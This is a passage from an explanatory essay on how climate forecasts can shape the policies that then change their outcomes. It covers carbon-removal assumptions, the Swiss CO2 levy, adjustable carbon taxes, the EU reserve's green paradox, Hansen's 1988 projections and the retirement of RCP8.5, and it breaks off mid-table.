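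If governments relax for this reason, the forecast of 2°C becomes self-defeating. Suppose they count on removing 10 billion tonnes of CO2 a year for fifty years and then remove nothing. At 0.45°C of warming per trillion tonnes, the world ends up more than 0.2°C hotter than planned. In the early 2020s, methods other than planting trees and managing land removed a little over one million tonnes a year, several thousand times less than the planned 10 billion.

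Documentary evidence indicates that the scenarios reached the people who set the targets. IPCC scientists presented their findings to negotiators in formal sessions between 2013 and 2015, and the Paris Agreement then committed countries to balancing emissions with removals in the second half of the century. It is much harder to show that governments cut emissions less as a result. Emissions kept rising after modellers began to rely on carbon removal, but they had already been rising for decades.

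Experiments give stronger evidence of cause because researchers control who gets the information. Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues (2017) gave 984 American adults information about different ways of removing CO2, then asked about policies to cut emissions. People who read about burning plants and burying the CO2, or about machines that capture it from the air, saw climate change as less of a threat, which lowered their support for cuts. This indirect effect was sometimes partly offset by others, and reading about planting forests did not produce it. Survey answers are also weak evidence of what a finance minister would decide.

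The scenarios for the next IPCC report could still encourage delay. The low-to-negative path cuts emissions later than the low path but is a tenth of a degree cooler in 2100, so a minister who looks only at the temperature could conclude that waiting does no harm.

### Climate talks as a tragedy of the commons

Kopec's argument about climate negotiations concerns a whole model, the tragedy of the commons, rather than a single number. In this model, each user of a shared resource gains from using more of it, while everyone shares the cost. *Game Theory and the Self-Fulfilling Climate Tragedy* illustrates this with ten farmers who graze goats on one field. If each farmer keeps one goat, each earns £1. But each farmer earns most by keeping ten goats, whatever the others do, and if all of them do this, the field is ruined and they earn about a penny in total. Applied to CO2 emissions instead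 of goats, the model predicts that countries will break every agreement.

Kopec suggests that negotiators who have learned this model expect other countries to cheat, and so cheat first. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied financial models that came true because people used them, and Kopec borrows five warning signs of such models from him. Such a model rests on false assumptions, looks scientific, and is simple but explains a lot. People who reject it still have reason to use it because they expect others to, and acting on it can make its assumptions truer.

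The tragedy model seems to have all five features. It wrongly assumes that countries care only about economic output, when they often pass laws that cost them money. The IPCC endorsed the model with high confidence in 2014. A negotiator who thinks the model is wrong still has to guess what the others will do, and they may believe it. Kopec also thinks that since the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, countries have come to behave more as the model assumes.

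His best evidence comes from other settings. After 1973, stock option traders adopted a pricing formula, and market prices came to match it, and kept matching it until the violent swings of the late 1980s. In experiments on dividing money, students who had taken economics courses made and accepted more selfish offers than students who had not. The courses could have influenced them, but selfish students may also be more likely to choose economics.

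Kopec's evidence on climate talks is mainly a correlation. He counted academic articles that cite Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay on the tragedy of the commons. After 1992, the number that also mention climate change grew about 81-fold, compared with 12-fold for all articles citing the essay, and the mood of the negotiations changed over the same period. But research on climate change was growing enormously anyway, and academics would naturally turn to a model of failure while the talks were failing. A reviewer of Kopec's article offered another explanation, that governments had come to rely on economics in general.

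The 2015 Paris Agreement is also inconclusive. Kopec took it as a possible sign that the model was losing its influence, but it could equally mean that the model never described countries' behaviour well.

Kopec concedes that he has not shown the effect. To do so, researchers would have to ask leaders and negotiators whether the model changed their thinking, then check whether they acted differently. MacKenzie made his case about options trading this way, and there researchers could trace the formula to the traders who used it. An easier test would be to randomly assign trainee diplomats to learn different models before a practice negotiation, then count how many in each group break their promises.

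## Carbon prices that adjust automatically to emissions or temperature

A government that doubts its forecast for 2050 can pass a law that sets a starting carbon price and a rule for changing it, such as raising the tax whenever measured emissions exceed a target. The price in 2045 then depends on emissions measured in the early 2040s rather than on a forecast from the 2020s. The rule also gives people something definite to plan around, which is what Lucas asked policymakers to do. But people who can foresee how the rule will work may act before it changes the price, which can weaken the rule or even reverse its effect.

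### The Swiss levy on heating fuels

Switzerland used such a rule to raise its carbon levy between 2008 and 2022. In 2005 its government proposed a levy of 35 Swiss francs (CHF) per tonne of CO2 from heating fuels such as oil and gas. In 2007 parliament instead approved a levy in three steps, each to take effect only if emissions had not fallen far enough, according to the Swiss government's *CO2 levy on heating fuels to be introduced as of January 2008* (2007). Later ordinances added further steps, which appear in droit-bilingue.ch's *Ordinance of 30 November 2012 for the Reduction of CO2 Emissions* (2012). The table gives emissions and thresholds as a share of the 1990 level.

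| Year measured | Levy rises if emissions exceed | Actual emissions | Levy per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 94% | 95.4% | CHF 12 from 2008 |
| 2007 | 90% | Below the threshold | Stayed at CHF 12 |
| 2008 | 86.5% | Above the threshold | CHF 36 from 2010 |
| 2012 | 79% | Above the threshold | CHF 60 from 2014 |
| 2014 | 76% (to CHF 72) or 78% (to CHF 84) | 78.6% | CHF 84 from 2016 |
| 2016 | 73% (to CHF 96) or 76% (to CHF 120) | About 75% | CHF 96 from 2018 |
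| 2020 | 67% | 69% | CHF 120 from 2022 |

A mild winter reduces heating even if nobody replaces a boiler, so officials correct emissions for temperature and sunshine before comparing them with the thresholds. They correct only emissions from heating rooms, which the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *Émissions de gaz à effet de serre* (2016) puts at 80% of emissions from heating oil and 60% of those from gas. Actual emissions in 2016 were 16.24 million tonnes, about 69% of the 1990 level and well under the threshold. But Le News' *Tax to rise as Switzerland misses emissions target* (2017) reported a corrected figure of 17.61 million, which was above the threshold, so the levy rose.

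The levy lagged two years behind emissions, because the figures for each year came out the following summer and a rise took effect the January after that. In June 2021 Swiss voters rejected a new CO2 law that included higher carbon taxes and a levy on plane tickets, but the rule still applied. A month later the 2020 figures showed that Switzerland had missed its target again, and the levy went up to CHF 120, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss narrowly miss CO2 emission targets*.

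Current law provides for no further increase, according to the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *CO₂ statistics* (2026). Swissinfo reported that the government wants a new emissions trading system after 2030.

Switzerland missed six of the seven targets in the table, but the levy did reduce emissions. In *From Taxes to Transition*, Schäfer (2026) compared Switzerland with a weighted mix of nine similar countries, the method Andersson used for Sweden. Emissions from buildings averaged 6.5% lower than in the mix from 2008 to 2021, and the gap became clear only after the levy rose from CHF 36 to 60 in 2014. The early steps were probably too small to matter much, since CHF 12 a tonne added only about 3 cents to a litre of heating oil.

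There is some evidence that people responded to the increases they expected. The Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *Fact Sheet on the Impact Assessment and Evaluation of the CO2 Levy* (2018) gives two model estimates of the CO2 saved from 2005 to 2015. One model counted only immediate reactions to the current price and gave 4.1 million tonnes. The other included slower effects, such as investment in anticipation of later increases, and gave 8.6 million, or 6.9 million without the contribution of other policies. The models differ in too many ways for the gap to measure anticipation. But a survey of about 4,000 companies found that firms had reacted particularly to the levy's announcement, and that several small firms had prepared for further increases although the current rate hardly affected them.

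Anticipating a step in the levy can also prevent it. Emissions in 2014 were only about 150,000 tonnes, or 0.8%, above the threshold for raising the levy to CHF 84 rather than 72. If households had confidently expected 84 and cut their heating by 1% more than they would have for 72, the levy would have risen only to 72 and their expectation would have been wrong. Forecasts face this problem when a policy switches on at a threshold, and a rule with many small steps mostly avoids it.

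### Adjusting an American carbon tax

American interest in such rules comes from the political objection that a carbon tax doesn't guarantee any particular level of emissions. Hafstead, Metcalf and Williams (2017), in *Adding Quantity Certainty to a Carbon Tax Through a Tax Adjustment Mechanism*, proposed that Congress commit in advance to changing the tax if emissions depart from a path set in law. Resources for the Future's *Carbon Tax Adjustment Mechanisms (TAMs)* argues that this could reassure environmentalists and would fit the national targets countries adopt under the Paris Agreement. The Energy Innovation and Carbon Dividend Act, a 2019 bill that never became law, would have worked this way, with a tax starting at $15 a tonne and rising by $10 a year, or by $15 after a year in which emissions missed their target.

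Hafstead and Williams (2018), in *Emissions Certainty Mechanisms*, list several alternatives to a tax rate that adjusts automatically. One is a "Carbon Fed", an independent body that would change the tax as the Federal Reserve changes interest rates. Brian Murray, Billy Pizer and Christina Reichert considered using new regulations as a backstop, and also spending any unexpected revenue on further emissions cuts. Spending the revenue this way makes sense because the extra money comes in when emissions are higher than expected. If a government with a tax of $100 per tonne expects emissions of 20 billion tonnes and they turn out to be 30 billion, it collects an extra $1 trillion.

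An invented example shows how much of a forecasting error an adjustable tax can correct. Emissions are 40 billion tonnes in 2025, and the target falls evenly to 20 billion in 2050. Each $5 of tax cuts emissions by a billion tonnes. Forecasters expect emissions without a tax to stay at 40 billion, so the government schedules a tax that rises by $4 a year to $100 in 2050. In fact, emissions without a tax would climb steadily to 50 billion by 2050. Under the rule, the government compares emissions with the target every five years and adds $5 to the tax in all later years for each billion tonnes of excess. The table shows the position just before each review.

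| Year | Target (billion tonnes) | Emissions, fixed schedule | Tax with the rule | Emissions with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 36 | 38 | $20 | 38 |
| 2035 | 32 | 36 | $50 | 34 |
| 2040 | 28 | 34 | $80 | 30 |
| 2045 | 24 | 32 | $110 | 26 |
| 2050 | 20 | 30 | $140 | 22 |

Emissions in 2050 are 10 billion tonnes above the target under the fixed schedule and 2 billion above it under the rule. The 2 billion comes from growth since the last review. Over the 25 years, total emissions exceed the target path by 125 billion tonnes under the fixed schedule and 25 billion under the rule.

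This rule still relies on a forecast that a $5 tax increase removes a billion tonnes of emissions. If people respond 40% more strongly than that, each correction removes 1.4 times the excess. The next review has to undo the extra 0.4, so the errors shrink as long as the law also lets the tax fall. If people respond more than twice as strongly as the law assumes, each correction overshoots by more than the original error, and emissions swing further and further from the target. Slow reactions can cause similar trouble, because owners may take ten years to replace boilers and power stations. A review after five years then measures only part of the last increase's effect and may add another, unnecessary increase.

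This rule works better when companies anticipate it. A company that expects emissions to grow faster than the forecast will plan for a tax of about $140 in 2050 instead of the scheduled $100. If it builds cleaner plants early, emissions fall sooner and some of the tax increases become unnecessary.

A carbon tax that adjusts automatically to emissions makes future emissions more certain but the tax rate less certain. In the example, the 2050 tax could be $100 or $140 depending on growth, which no company controls. *Designing and Evaluating a US Carbon Tax Adjustment Mechanism* (Hafstead and Williams, 2020) compares different versions and finds that most design choices improve some outcomes and worsen others, so the best version depends on what legislators want from it.

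### A tax that follows the temperature

In *An Evidence-Based Approach to Pricing CO2 Emissions* (2013), the Canadian economist McKitrick argues against adjusting a carbon tax according to emissions, because governments "get into trouble when they try to control both the price and the quantity". He would tie the tax to warming instead. McKitrick is a prominent doubter of mainstream climate forecasts, and the Global Warming Policy Foundation, a British group critical of climate policy, published the essay.

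His tax starts at about $10 a tonne and rises if the air over the tropics gets warmer. He chose the layer from near the surface to 16 km up, between 20 degrees north and south, because climate models predict that CO2 warms it early and strongly. Other influences, such as ozone loss and changes in the sun, should affect it much less. Satellites and weather balloons already measure its temperature. If the layer warmed by 1.2°C a decade, the top of the range he attributes to the IPCC, the tax would pass $200 a tonne by 2100.

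If the tax rises in proportion to temperature, that implies a rate of a little under $20 per degree. Warming at the bottom of the range, 0.2°C a decade, would leave the tax at around $40 in 2100. Satellites have recorded between 0.1 and 0.2°C of warming a decade since 1979. At that pace, a tax introduced in 2013 would be no more than about $15 today.

The political attraction is that people who disagree about the climate could vote for the same law. Doubters would expect the tax to stay near $10, and people who fear rapid warming would expect it to climb. McKitrick also thinks his tax would remove a form of forecast feedback, because it would depend on temperature readings, which nobody can change by making a prediction. Investors in energy now bet on laws that their own predictions may influence. McKitrick cites the financier Jeremy Grantham, who announced that his fund would soon sell its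 coal holdings and who also pays for a climate institute that is strongly critical of fossil fuels.

McKitrick's formula uses measured temperature instead of a climate forecast, but the tax still depends on a judgment about damage. Temperature data can't determine whether a degree of warming should add $20 or $200 to the tax. The formula doesn't answer Pindyck's objection that nobody knows how damage rises with temperature.

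The other weakness is timing. Someone who burns a tonne of coal today pays $10, even if that tonne contributes to severe warming for centuries. McKitrick replies that the tropical air gives early warning and that investors look ahead, since a company building a pulp mill cares about the tax in ten years' time. That is a fair point about the company, but a driver with an old car doesn't plan that far ahead. The tax rises from $10 to $200 at an average of about 3.5% a year. Most oil companies can earn more than that elsewhere, so the rise gives them little reason to cause a green paradox by selling early.

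The legal scholar Shi-Ling Hsu suggested in 2011 that firms should be able to buy contracts covering the tax up to 30 years ahead. McKitrick thinks the prices of these contracts would be the world's most accurate climate forecast, because traders with better information would profit by trading on it. If a contract for 2050 cost $30 and each degree added $20 to the tax, traders would be expecting 1°C of tropical warming.

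Anyone inferring a forecast from that price would have to allow for political risk. If traders thought there was an even chance that the government would abolish the tax before 2050, the contract would cost only $15, and a reader who overlooked this risk would conclude that traders expected a quarter of a degree. Given repeals like Australia's, the discount for a 30-year contract could be large.

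If only one country adopted the tax, the contract price would be close to an ordinary forecast, because one country's emissions barely affect the temperature. If every country adopted it, an expected tax of $200 would lead to emissions cuts that made a $200 tax less likely, and traders who ignored those cuts would lose money. The price would then settle at a self-consistent forecast, without any single forecaster having to know how strongly people react.

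### The European reserve

The European Union's emissions trading system adjusts the number of allowances instead of the price. It does this through a "market stability reserve", introduced in 2019 after years of surplus and low prices. Once a year, officials add up the unused allowances that firms hold. If the total is above 1,096 million, the reserve withholds 24% of that total from coming auctions. If it is between 833 and 1,096 million, the reserve withholds the amount above 833 million. If it is below 400 million, the reserve returns 100 million allowances to auction. The reserve can currently hold at most 400 million allowances, and the EU cancels the rest. It has cancelled more than 3 billion since 2023, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026).

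Firms save allowances partly because they expect to need them later, and this gives the reserve a strange side effect. Reyer Gerlagh, Roweno Heijmans and Knut Einar Rosendahl, in *An Endogenous Emissions Cap Produces a Green Paradox* (2021), showed that an expected fall in future demand for allowances can raise total emissions. A simplified example shows how:

1. Firms hold 1,500 million saved allowances because they expect scarcity in the 2030s. The reserve is already full, so the EU cancels everything it takes in.
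2. The reserve takes 360 million in the first year, 274 million in the second and 33 million in the third, which leaves firms with 833 million. The EU has cancelled 667 million.
3. Now suppose that, before any of this, a government announces that it will close its coal-fired power stations in 2035. Firms expect allowances to be cheaper after 2035, so saving them is less worthwhile. They sell some, the price falls, and the buyers emit an extra 100 million tonnes straight away.
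4. Firms now hold only 1,400 million. The reserve takes 336 million and then 231 million, which again leaves 833 million. The EU has cancelled 567 million, 100 million fewer than before.
5. In the 2030s firms have as many allowances as they would have had without the announcement, and they use them all. Emissions in that decade are the same, so total emissions are 100 million tonnes higher.

With a fixed cap and no reserve, emitting the extra 100 million tonnes would have left 100 million fewer saved allowances, and later emissions would have been lower by the same amount. A forecast of cheap batteries could have the same effect as the coal announcement, so the reserve removes the protection that an ordinary cap gives against forecast feedback.

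This happens because a large surplus can mean either that firms have more allowances than they will ever need or that they are saving them because they expect a shortage. The reserve takes in more allowances in either case, so it can reduce supply just when firms expect a shortage. A policy that cuts emissions immediately has the opposite effect to the coal announcement, because it enlarges the surplus and leads to more cancellations. The size of these effects depends on how far ahead firms plan. A firm that plans only three years ahead will not react to news about 2035.

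On 24 November 2026 the European Parliament voted by 403 to 78 to raise the limit on the reserve's stock from 400 to 700 million allowances (Votemap, *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*). The old limit applies until the decision takes effect, three days after its official publication. Under the new limit, the reserve in the example would keep the first 300 million allowances it took in. The EU would cancel 367 million allowances without the coal announcement and 267 million with it, so the announcement would still raise total emissions by 100 million tonnes. But if the reserve's stock never exceeded the limit, the EU would cancel nothing, and the announcement would change only the timing of emissions.

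The European Commission also proposed in July 2026 to cut the reserve's intake rate from 24% to 12%, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden* (2026). Parliament and the member states still need to agree to the proposal. A lower rate would weaken the paradox, because firms could use more of their savings before the reserve reduced the auctions.

A rule that responds to the price avoids the confusion, since expected scarcity raises the price and an expected surplus lowers it. The EU will partly do this in its second trading system, which covers buildings and road transport and is due to start in 2028. Its reserve will release 40 million allowances if the price rises above €45 a tonne in 2020 prices, according to The Brussels Times' *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch* (2026).

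### Steering a tax by a market forecast

The Swiss levy and McKitrick's tax respond to things that have already happened, so they adjust slowly. A government could react sooner if it set its tax according to a market's forecast of emissions or CO2. Ben Bernanke and Michael Woodford examined the same idea for central banks in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (1997). Suppose a central bank raises interest rates whenever private forecasters expect inflation above its target, and does this so well that inflation always returns to the target. Forecasters who understand this will always predict the target, so the bank can't learn from their forecasts where to set interest rates.

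For a carbon tax, suppose traders bet on emissions in 2050 and the government wants them to be 20 billion tonnes. Traders know that emissions without a tax would be s, which is either 40 or 50 billion. The government doesn't know which. As before, each $5 of tax removes a billion tonnes, so if the tax is T, the market's forecast is

F = s − T/5.

The government charges $100 plus c dollars for each billion tonnes by which the forecast exceeds 20:

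T = 100 + c(F − 20).

Putting the second equation into the first gives

F − 20 = (s − 40)/(1 + c/5).

If s is 40, the forecast is 20 and the tax is $100 for any value of c. The table shows what happens if s is 50, in which case the government needs a tax of $150 to reach its target.

| Reaction, c | Market forecast if s = 50 | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 30 | $100 |
| $5 | 25 | $125 |
| $20 | 22 | $140 |
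| $95 | 20.5 | $147.50 |

As the government reacts more strongly, emissions come closer to the target, but it becomes harder to tell from the forecast whether s is 40 or 50. When c is $95, the forecasts in the two cases differ by only half a billion tonnes, so a market error of a billion tonnes would hide the difference. A government that reacted fully would always see a forecast of 20. It couldn't tell whether to charge $100 or $150, so it would miss the target in at least one case, and the traders who trusted it to hit the target would be wrong.

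Bernanke and Woodford concluded that a central bank should combine private forecasts with its own model of the economy instead of relying on the forecasts alone. A climate ministry could do the same by estimating s itself and using the market as a check. If c were moderate and the ministry knew how strongly people respond to the tax, it could also work out s by adding T/5 back to the market's forecast. In the second row of the table, this gives 25 + 125/5 = 50.

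If traders bet on the future carbon tax and the government then charged whatever they predicted, any prediction would come true, whether it was $10, $100 or $150. Traders would have no reason to study emissions, only to guess what other traders would guess. To get useful information, the government has to ask traders what emissions would be at each possible tax, which is the idea behind decision markets.

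## Judging a forecast after policy has responded to it

Suppose a forecaster publishes a CO2 forecast of 700 ppm for 2100, and the level that year turns out to be 575 ppm. Governments may have reacted to the forecast by cutting emissions. Or the forecaster may have overestimated coal use, in which case the level would have been 575 ppm even if nobody had read the forecast. The forecast is off by 125 ppm either way, so we can't tell from the size of the error which happened. But people deciding whether to trust the next forecast need to know whether this one was wrong or whether governments acted on it.

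### Checking the climate model on its own

A warming projection combines a path of emissions, which depends on what people do, with a climate model, which represents the physics. The standard way to separate errors in the two is to run the model with actual emissions and check whether it produces the observed temperature. If it does, the projection's error came from the emissions path.

Rerunning a model from the 1970s is rarely practical, but there is a shortcut. McKitrick (2020) describes a projection as having two parts, the sensitivity of the climate and the growth in radiative forcing. Forcing is the extra heating, in watts per square metre, that comes from greenhouse gases and other influences. Over a few decades, warming is roughly proportional to it:

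ΔT = TCR × ΔF / 3.7

Here ΔT is the warming, ΔF is the increase in forcing, and 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of CO2. TCR, the transient climate response, is the warming the world would reach by the time CO2 doubled.

Suppose an old model projected 0.6°C of warming from 1.2 watts per square metre of extra forcing, and the world warmed by 0.4°C from 0.8 watts. The projection and the observations both imply a transient climate response (TCR) of 1.85°C, so the model was right and the 0.2°C error came from an emissions path that was too high. If the model had projected 0.6°C from 0.8 watts, the temperature error would be the same, but the model's TCR would be almost 2.8°C, and that would cause the error.

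### Hansen's projections of 1988

In June 1988 the climatologist James Hansen told a US Senate committee that he was 99% confident the world was really warming. He also showed projections from a model at NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, which he directed. *Global climate changes as forecast by Goddard Institute for Space Studies three-dimensional model* (Hansen, Fung and colleagues, 1988) reports the model runs, which used three scenarios for greenhouse gases.

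In the early decades, the scenarios differed most in their treatment of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans that trap heat and destroy ozone. Climate Audit's *Hansen Scenarios A and B* (2008), a critic's reconstruction, found that Hansen's team had doubled the CFC amounts in Scenario A to stand in for other gases. Gavin Schmidt, who now directs Hansen's former institute, compared the scenarios with measurements in RealClimate's *The greenhouse effect is here* (2018).

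| Scenario | CFC emissions | Forcing compared with reality | Warming per decade, 1984–2017 (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Grow by 3% a year | Almost double | 0.33 |
| B | Growth slows to zero by 2010 | 20–30% too high | 0.28 |
| C | Fall to zero by 2000 | About 40% too low | 0.16 |
| Measured | | | 0.19–0.21 |

Hansen's team had called Scenario B perhaps the most plausible, but it projected faster warming than occurred. Schmidt found that it overestimated the forcing from CFCs by almost as much as it overestimated total forcing. Its estimate for CO2 was close. Its estimates for methane and nitrous oxide were too high, but the model also left out other human influences that roughly cancelled those errors.

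The CFC forecast failed because governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and phased out the gases. The amount of CFCs in the air hardly rose between 1988 and 2010, according to Skeptical Science's *Hansen 1988 Update*. Hansen and Sato (2001) calculated that the growth of greenhouse forcing had slowed from almost 5 watts per square meter per century around 1980 to about 3, largely because of international cooperation.

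Policy therefore made Hansen's projection too high, but his projection didn't cause the policy. His team had designed the scenarios in 1983, and governments signed the treaty nine months before he testified. They were responding to the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, who had warned in 1974 that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer. That warning also had a large effect on the climate. Hansen and Prather (1989), in *Greenhouse effect of chlorofluorocarbons and other trace gases*, estimated that if CFC production had kept growing as it did in the early 1970s, CFCs would by then have been adding to forcing faster than CO2 was.

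In *The Hansen forecasts 30 years later* (2018), the economist Ross McKitrick and the atmospheric scientist John Christy blame the model instead. They point out that temperatures had stayed close to Scenario C, and suggest that greenhouse gases kept rising but had very little effect after the 1990s.

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, including Schmidt, give a better-supported answer in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020). They found that from 1988 to 2017 Scenario B warmed 54% more than the world did, while its forcing grew 27% faster. It therefore had about a fifth too much warming for each unit of forcing (1.54 ÷ 1.27 ≈ 1.21). Part of that excess arises because models report air temperature everywhere, while the records use water temperatures at sea, which makes models look about 7% too warm. The rest is within the uncertainty of the data, though it suggests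 that Hansen's model was somewhat too sensitive. McKitrick and Christy are therefore right that the emissions path wasn't the only problem, but their explanation doesn't fit the continued warming since the 1990s.

Hansen's label for Scenario A made the dispute worse. In his testimony, which Salem Press reprints, he called the scenario "business as usual". Ten years later the climatologist Patrick Michaels showed Congress a graph of Scenario A alone and said the prediction had been wrong by 300%. Climate Audit blamed both men, Michaels for leaving out the other two scenarios and Hansen for the label.

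### Seventeen old projections

Hausfather and colleagues applied the same check to 17 projections from papers and IPCC reports published between 1970 and 2001. They called a projection consistent with the measurements if the 95% confidence range for the difference included zero.

Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observations on temperature alone. Four had projected too much warming and three too little. When the comparison used warming per unit of forcing instead, 14 were consistent. The IPCC's *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*, a chart in its 2021 report, uses the same comparison.

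The correction brought five projections into line with observations, but it had the opposite effect on one, published by J. Murray Mitchell in 1970. Mitchell got the temperature almost exactly right because two mistakes cancelled. Like several modellers of the 1970s, he ignored the time the oceans take to warm up, which made his model too sensitive, and he left out every greenhouse gas except CO2.

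Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, in which 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than predicting no change. The average was 0.69 both before and after the correction. The corrected test is easier to pass partly because estimates of past forcing are imprecise, which widens the test's confidence ranges. Still, the old models were clearly much better than a forecast of no change, and the study found no systematic tendency to overstate or understate warming.

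This method doesn't count errors in the emissions path against a forecast, whatever caused them. Most of the old projections overestimated CO2, some by as much as 40 ppm. Governments had hardly any climate policy before 2000, so the overestimates for those years must mostly be ordinary forecasting errors, not the result of people heeding the warning. Someone who uses a projection to set a carbon tax needs the emissions path to be right too. Judging that path requires an estimate of what people would have emitted without policy, which nobody can measure.

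### The rise and withdrawal of RCP8.5

The best-known argument about such an estimate concerns RCP8.5. Researchers published it in 2011 as the highest of four "representative concentration pathways" for climate models. The 8.5 is its radiative forcing in 2100, in watts per square metre. *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (Gavin Schmidt, 2026) traces its origins to 2007, when the IPCC wanted a set of pathways that spanned the scenarios already in the literature.

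RCP8.5 assumed no climate policy. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) estimates that about nine in ten of the published no-policy scenarios available when RCP8.5 was developed had lower emissions, though this share is not a probability. In the scenario, CO2 emissions triple by 2100 and coal use rises fivefold, with factories turning coal into vehicle fuel once oil runs short. This seemed less strange in 2011 than it does now, because world emissions had grown by 30% in the previous decade and coal use by nearly 50%.

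Many researchers then described RCP8.5 as "business as usual", as if it were the likely result of doing nothing. Hausfather, Peters and Forster partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who produced the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead* (Pielke, 2026) quotes the scientists Chris Field and Marcia McNutt, who in 2021 defended the phrase as "100% accurate" for a path with no climate policies. That is true if the phrase means only the absence of policy, but most readers take it to mean what will probably happen, and RCP8.5 was unusually high even among paths without climate policy.

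Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued in 2017 that such an expansion of coal was "exceptionally unlikely" (cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters urged researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. By then emissions had levelled off and were closer to RCP4.5, a middle scenario from the same set.

In April 2026 Van Vuuren and colleagues left such high emissions out of the scenarios for the next IPCC report. They wrote that these levels "have become implausible", and cited the falling cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. Schmidt calls the change a routine update that researchers had planned for years, but lowering the top of the range was not routine. Hausfather calculates that the highest scenarios in the three previous generations all led to between 4.6 and 4.9°C of warming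 in 2100. The highest in the new set leads to 3.3°C.

On 16 May President Trump wrote on social media that the United Nations' "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted that its projections "were WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" *Trump's false claims about the IPCC and 'RCP8.5' climate scenario* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026) explains that the IPCC had admitted nothing and doesn't produce or own the scenarios. RCP8.5 was also never a forecast of what would happen, so it isn't wrong just because it didn't happen. Trump's executive order of May 2025 was more accurate in complaining that federal agencies had used RCP8.5 misleadingly, since scientists had warned against presenting it as a likely outcome.

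Trump's reading could raise emissions. If governments conclude that the danger was imaginary and repeal their climate policies, the world will move towards the new high scenario, which assumes such repeals. A reassuring number has the same effect in the invented forecast with k = 1.2.

### How much of the fall is progress

Hausfather, Peters and Forster compared RCP8.5 with the path the world would follow under current policies and found a 1.7°C difference in warming in 2100. They attributed about 0.7°C of it to policy and cheaper technology. They did not count the other degree as progress, because they thought the world had never been heading for RCP8.5.

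The critics give progress less credit. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. titled a May 2026 post *No, RCP8.5 did not become implausible because of climate policy*, and told GB News (*Ditching of climate change forecast 'shows science isn't settled', top scientist claims*) that people had known for about a decade that the scenario was implausible. The energy analyst Michael Liebreich, in *RCP 8.5 is officially bollox*, relies on Ritchie and Dowlatabadi's finding that the world doesn't have enough recoverable coal to follow RCP8.5. If they are right, emissions could not have followed it even without climate policy.

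Scientists who worked on the new scenarios also differ in emphasis. Detlef van Vuuren told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 had "never been a likely outcome". His co-author Chris Smith said that it wasn't implausible in 2010 but became implausible because people slowed the growth of emissions. Both can be right, since an outcome can be unlikely without being implausible.

The amount of credit depends on the counterfactual, the path the world would have followed without the progress. The table uses the final version of the new scenarios, in which 2025 policies lead to 2.9°C of warming.

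| Assumed path without the progress | Warming in 2100 (°C) | Credit for progress (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| RCP8.5 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| SSP5-8.5, its successor from 2017 | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| Average of the no-policy paths in the IPCC's 2022 database | About 3.5 | 0.6 |
| The new high scenario, with existing policies repealed | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| The lowest no-policy paths | About 2.9 | About 0 |

The last row is approximate. Hausfather, Peters and Forster say that some no-policy paths had emissions as low as those in RCP4.5. The new current-policy scenario has emissions similar to those in RCP4.5's successor, SSP2-4.5.

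Using RCP8.5 as the counterfactual exaggerates progress, and using the lowest path assumes there was none. The average is the most defensible choice, but it probably understates the emissions the world was heading for in 2011, because modellers produced many of the paths in the 2022 database after clean energy had started to get cheaper. It also favours the futures that modellers wrote about most, as does weighting the IPCC's scenarios from 2000 equally.

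Climate Action Tracker, a research group that follows government policies, lowered its estimate of warming under existing policies from 3.6°C in 2015 to 2.6°C in 2026. Using one group's estimates avoids comparing different researchers' models, but the one-degree fall could still mean either that the world improved or that the 2015 estimate was too high.

Modelling choices alone can change a forecast a lot. *The Retreat Continues* (Pielke, 2026) compares projected CO2 emissions from fossil fuels up to 2100. They total 7,380 billion tonnes in SSP5-8.5. In the new current-policy scenario, they total 3,098 billion tonnes in the provisional version of April 2026 and 2,528 billion in the final version, released three months later. The drop of 570 billion tonnes between the two versions came from modellers replacing placeholder paths with finished ones, not from changes in policy.

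Even 0.6°C of real progress would not show that RCP8.5 was a self-defeating forecast. Japanese and German subsidies in the 1990s and 2000s helped to make solar panels cheap. RCP8.5 did not exist until 2011, so it can't have prompted those subsidies, although earlier warnings such as Hansen's might have. Nobody has shown that governments adopted later policies because of RCP8.5.

### Why the best forecast can look biased

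Economists judge forecasters by their whole record rather than by a single forecast. If the forecasts are too high or too low on average, economists usually conclude that the forecaster is irrational or has a reason to prefer errors in one direction. In *Forecasting with Feedback*, Robert Lieli and Augusto Nieto-Barthaburu show that a rational forecaster who wants only to be accurate can still produce biased forecasts when policymakers react to the forecast and the forecaster doesn't know how strongly.

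The invented forecast for 2100 illustrates their result. The level would be 700 ppm without new policy, and governments remove k ppm for every ppm by which the forecast exceeds 450. Suppose k is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.2. A forecaster who wants to be right on average publishes 585 ppm. Governments then remove 68 or 162 ppm, so the level will be 632 or 538 ppm, which averages 585.

Publishing a slightly lower number is more accurate. It makes governments react less, so the outcome depends less on the unknown k. This makes the forecast too low on average, but the smaller spread of outcomes more than makes up for it as long as the forecaster doesn't go too far. If μ is the average value of k and τ² is its variance, the most accurate forecast is too low by

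τ² / (τ² + (1 + μ)²) × (700 − 450).

The table gives the result for this case and for one in which governments are equally likely to ignore the forecast (k = 0) or react very strongly to it (k = 1.7). The average of k is 0.85 in both cases. The typical miss is the square root of the average squared error.

| Possible values of k | Forecast | Published (ppm) | Average outcome (ppm) | Typical miss (ppm) |
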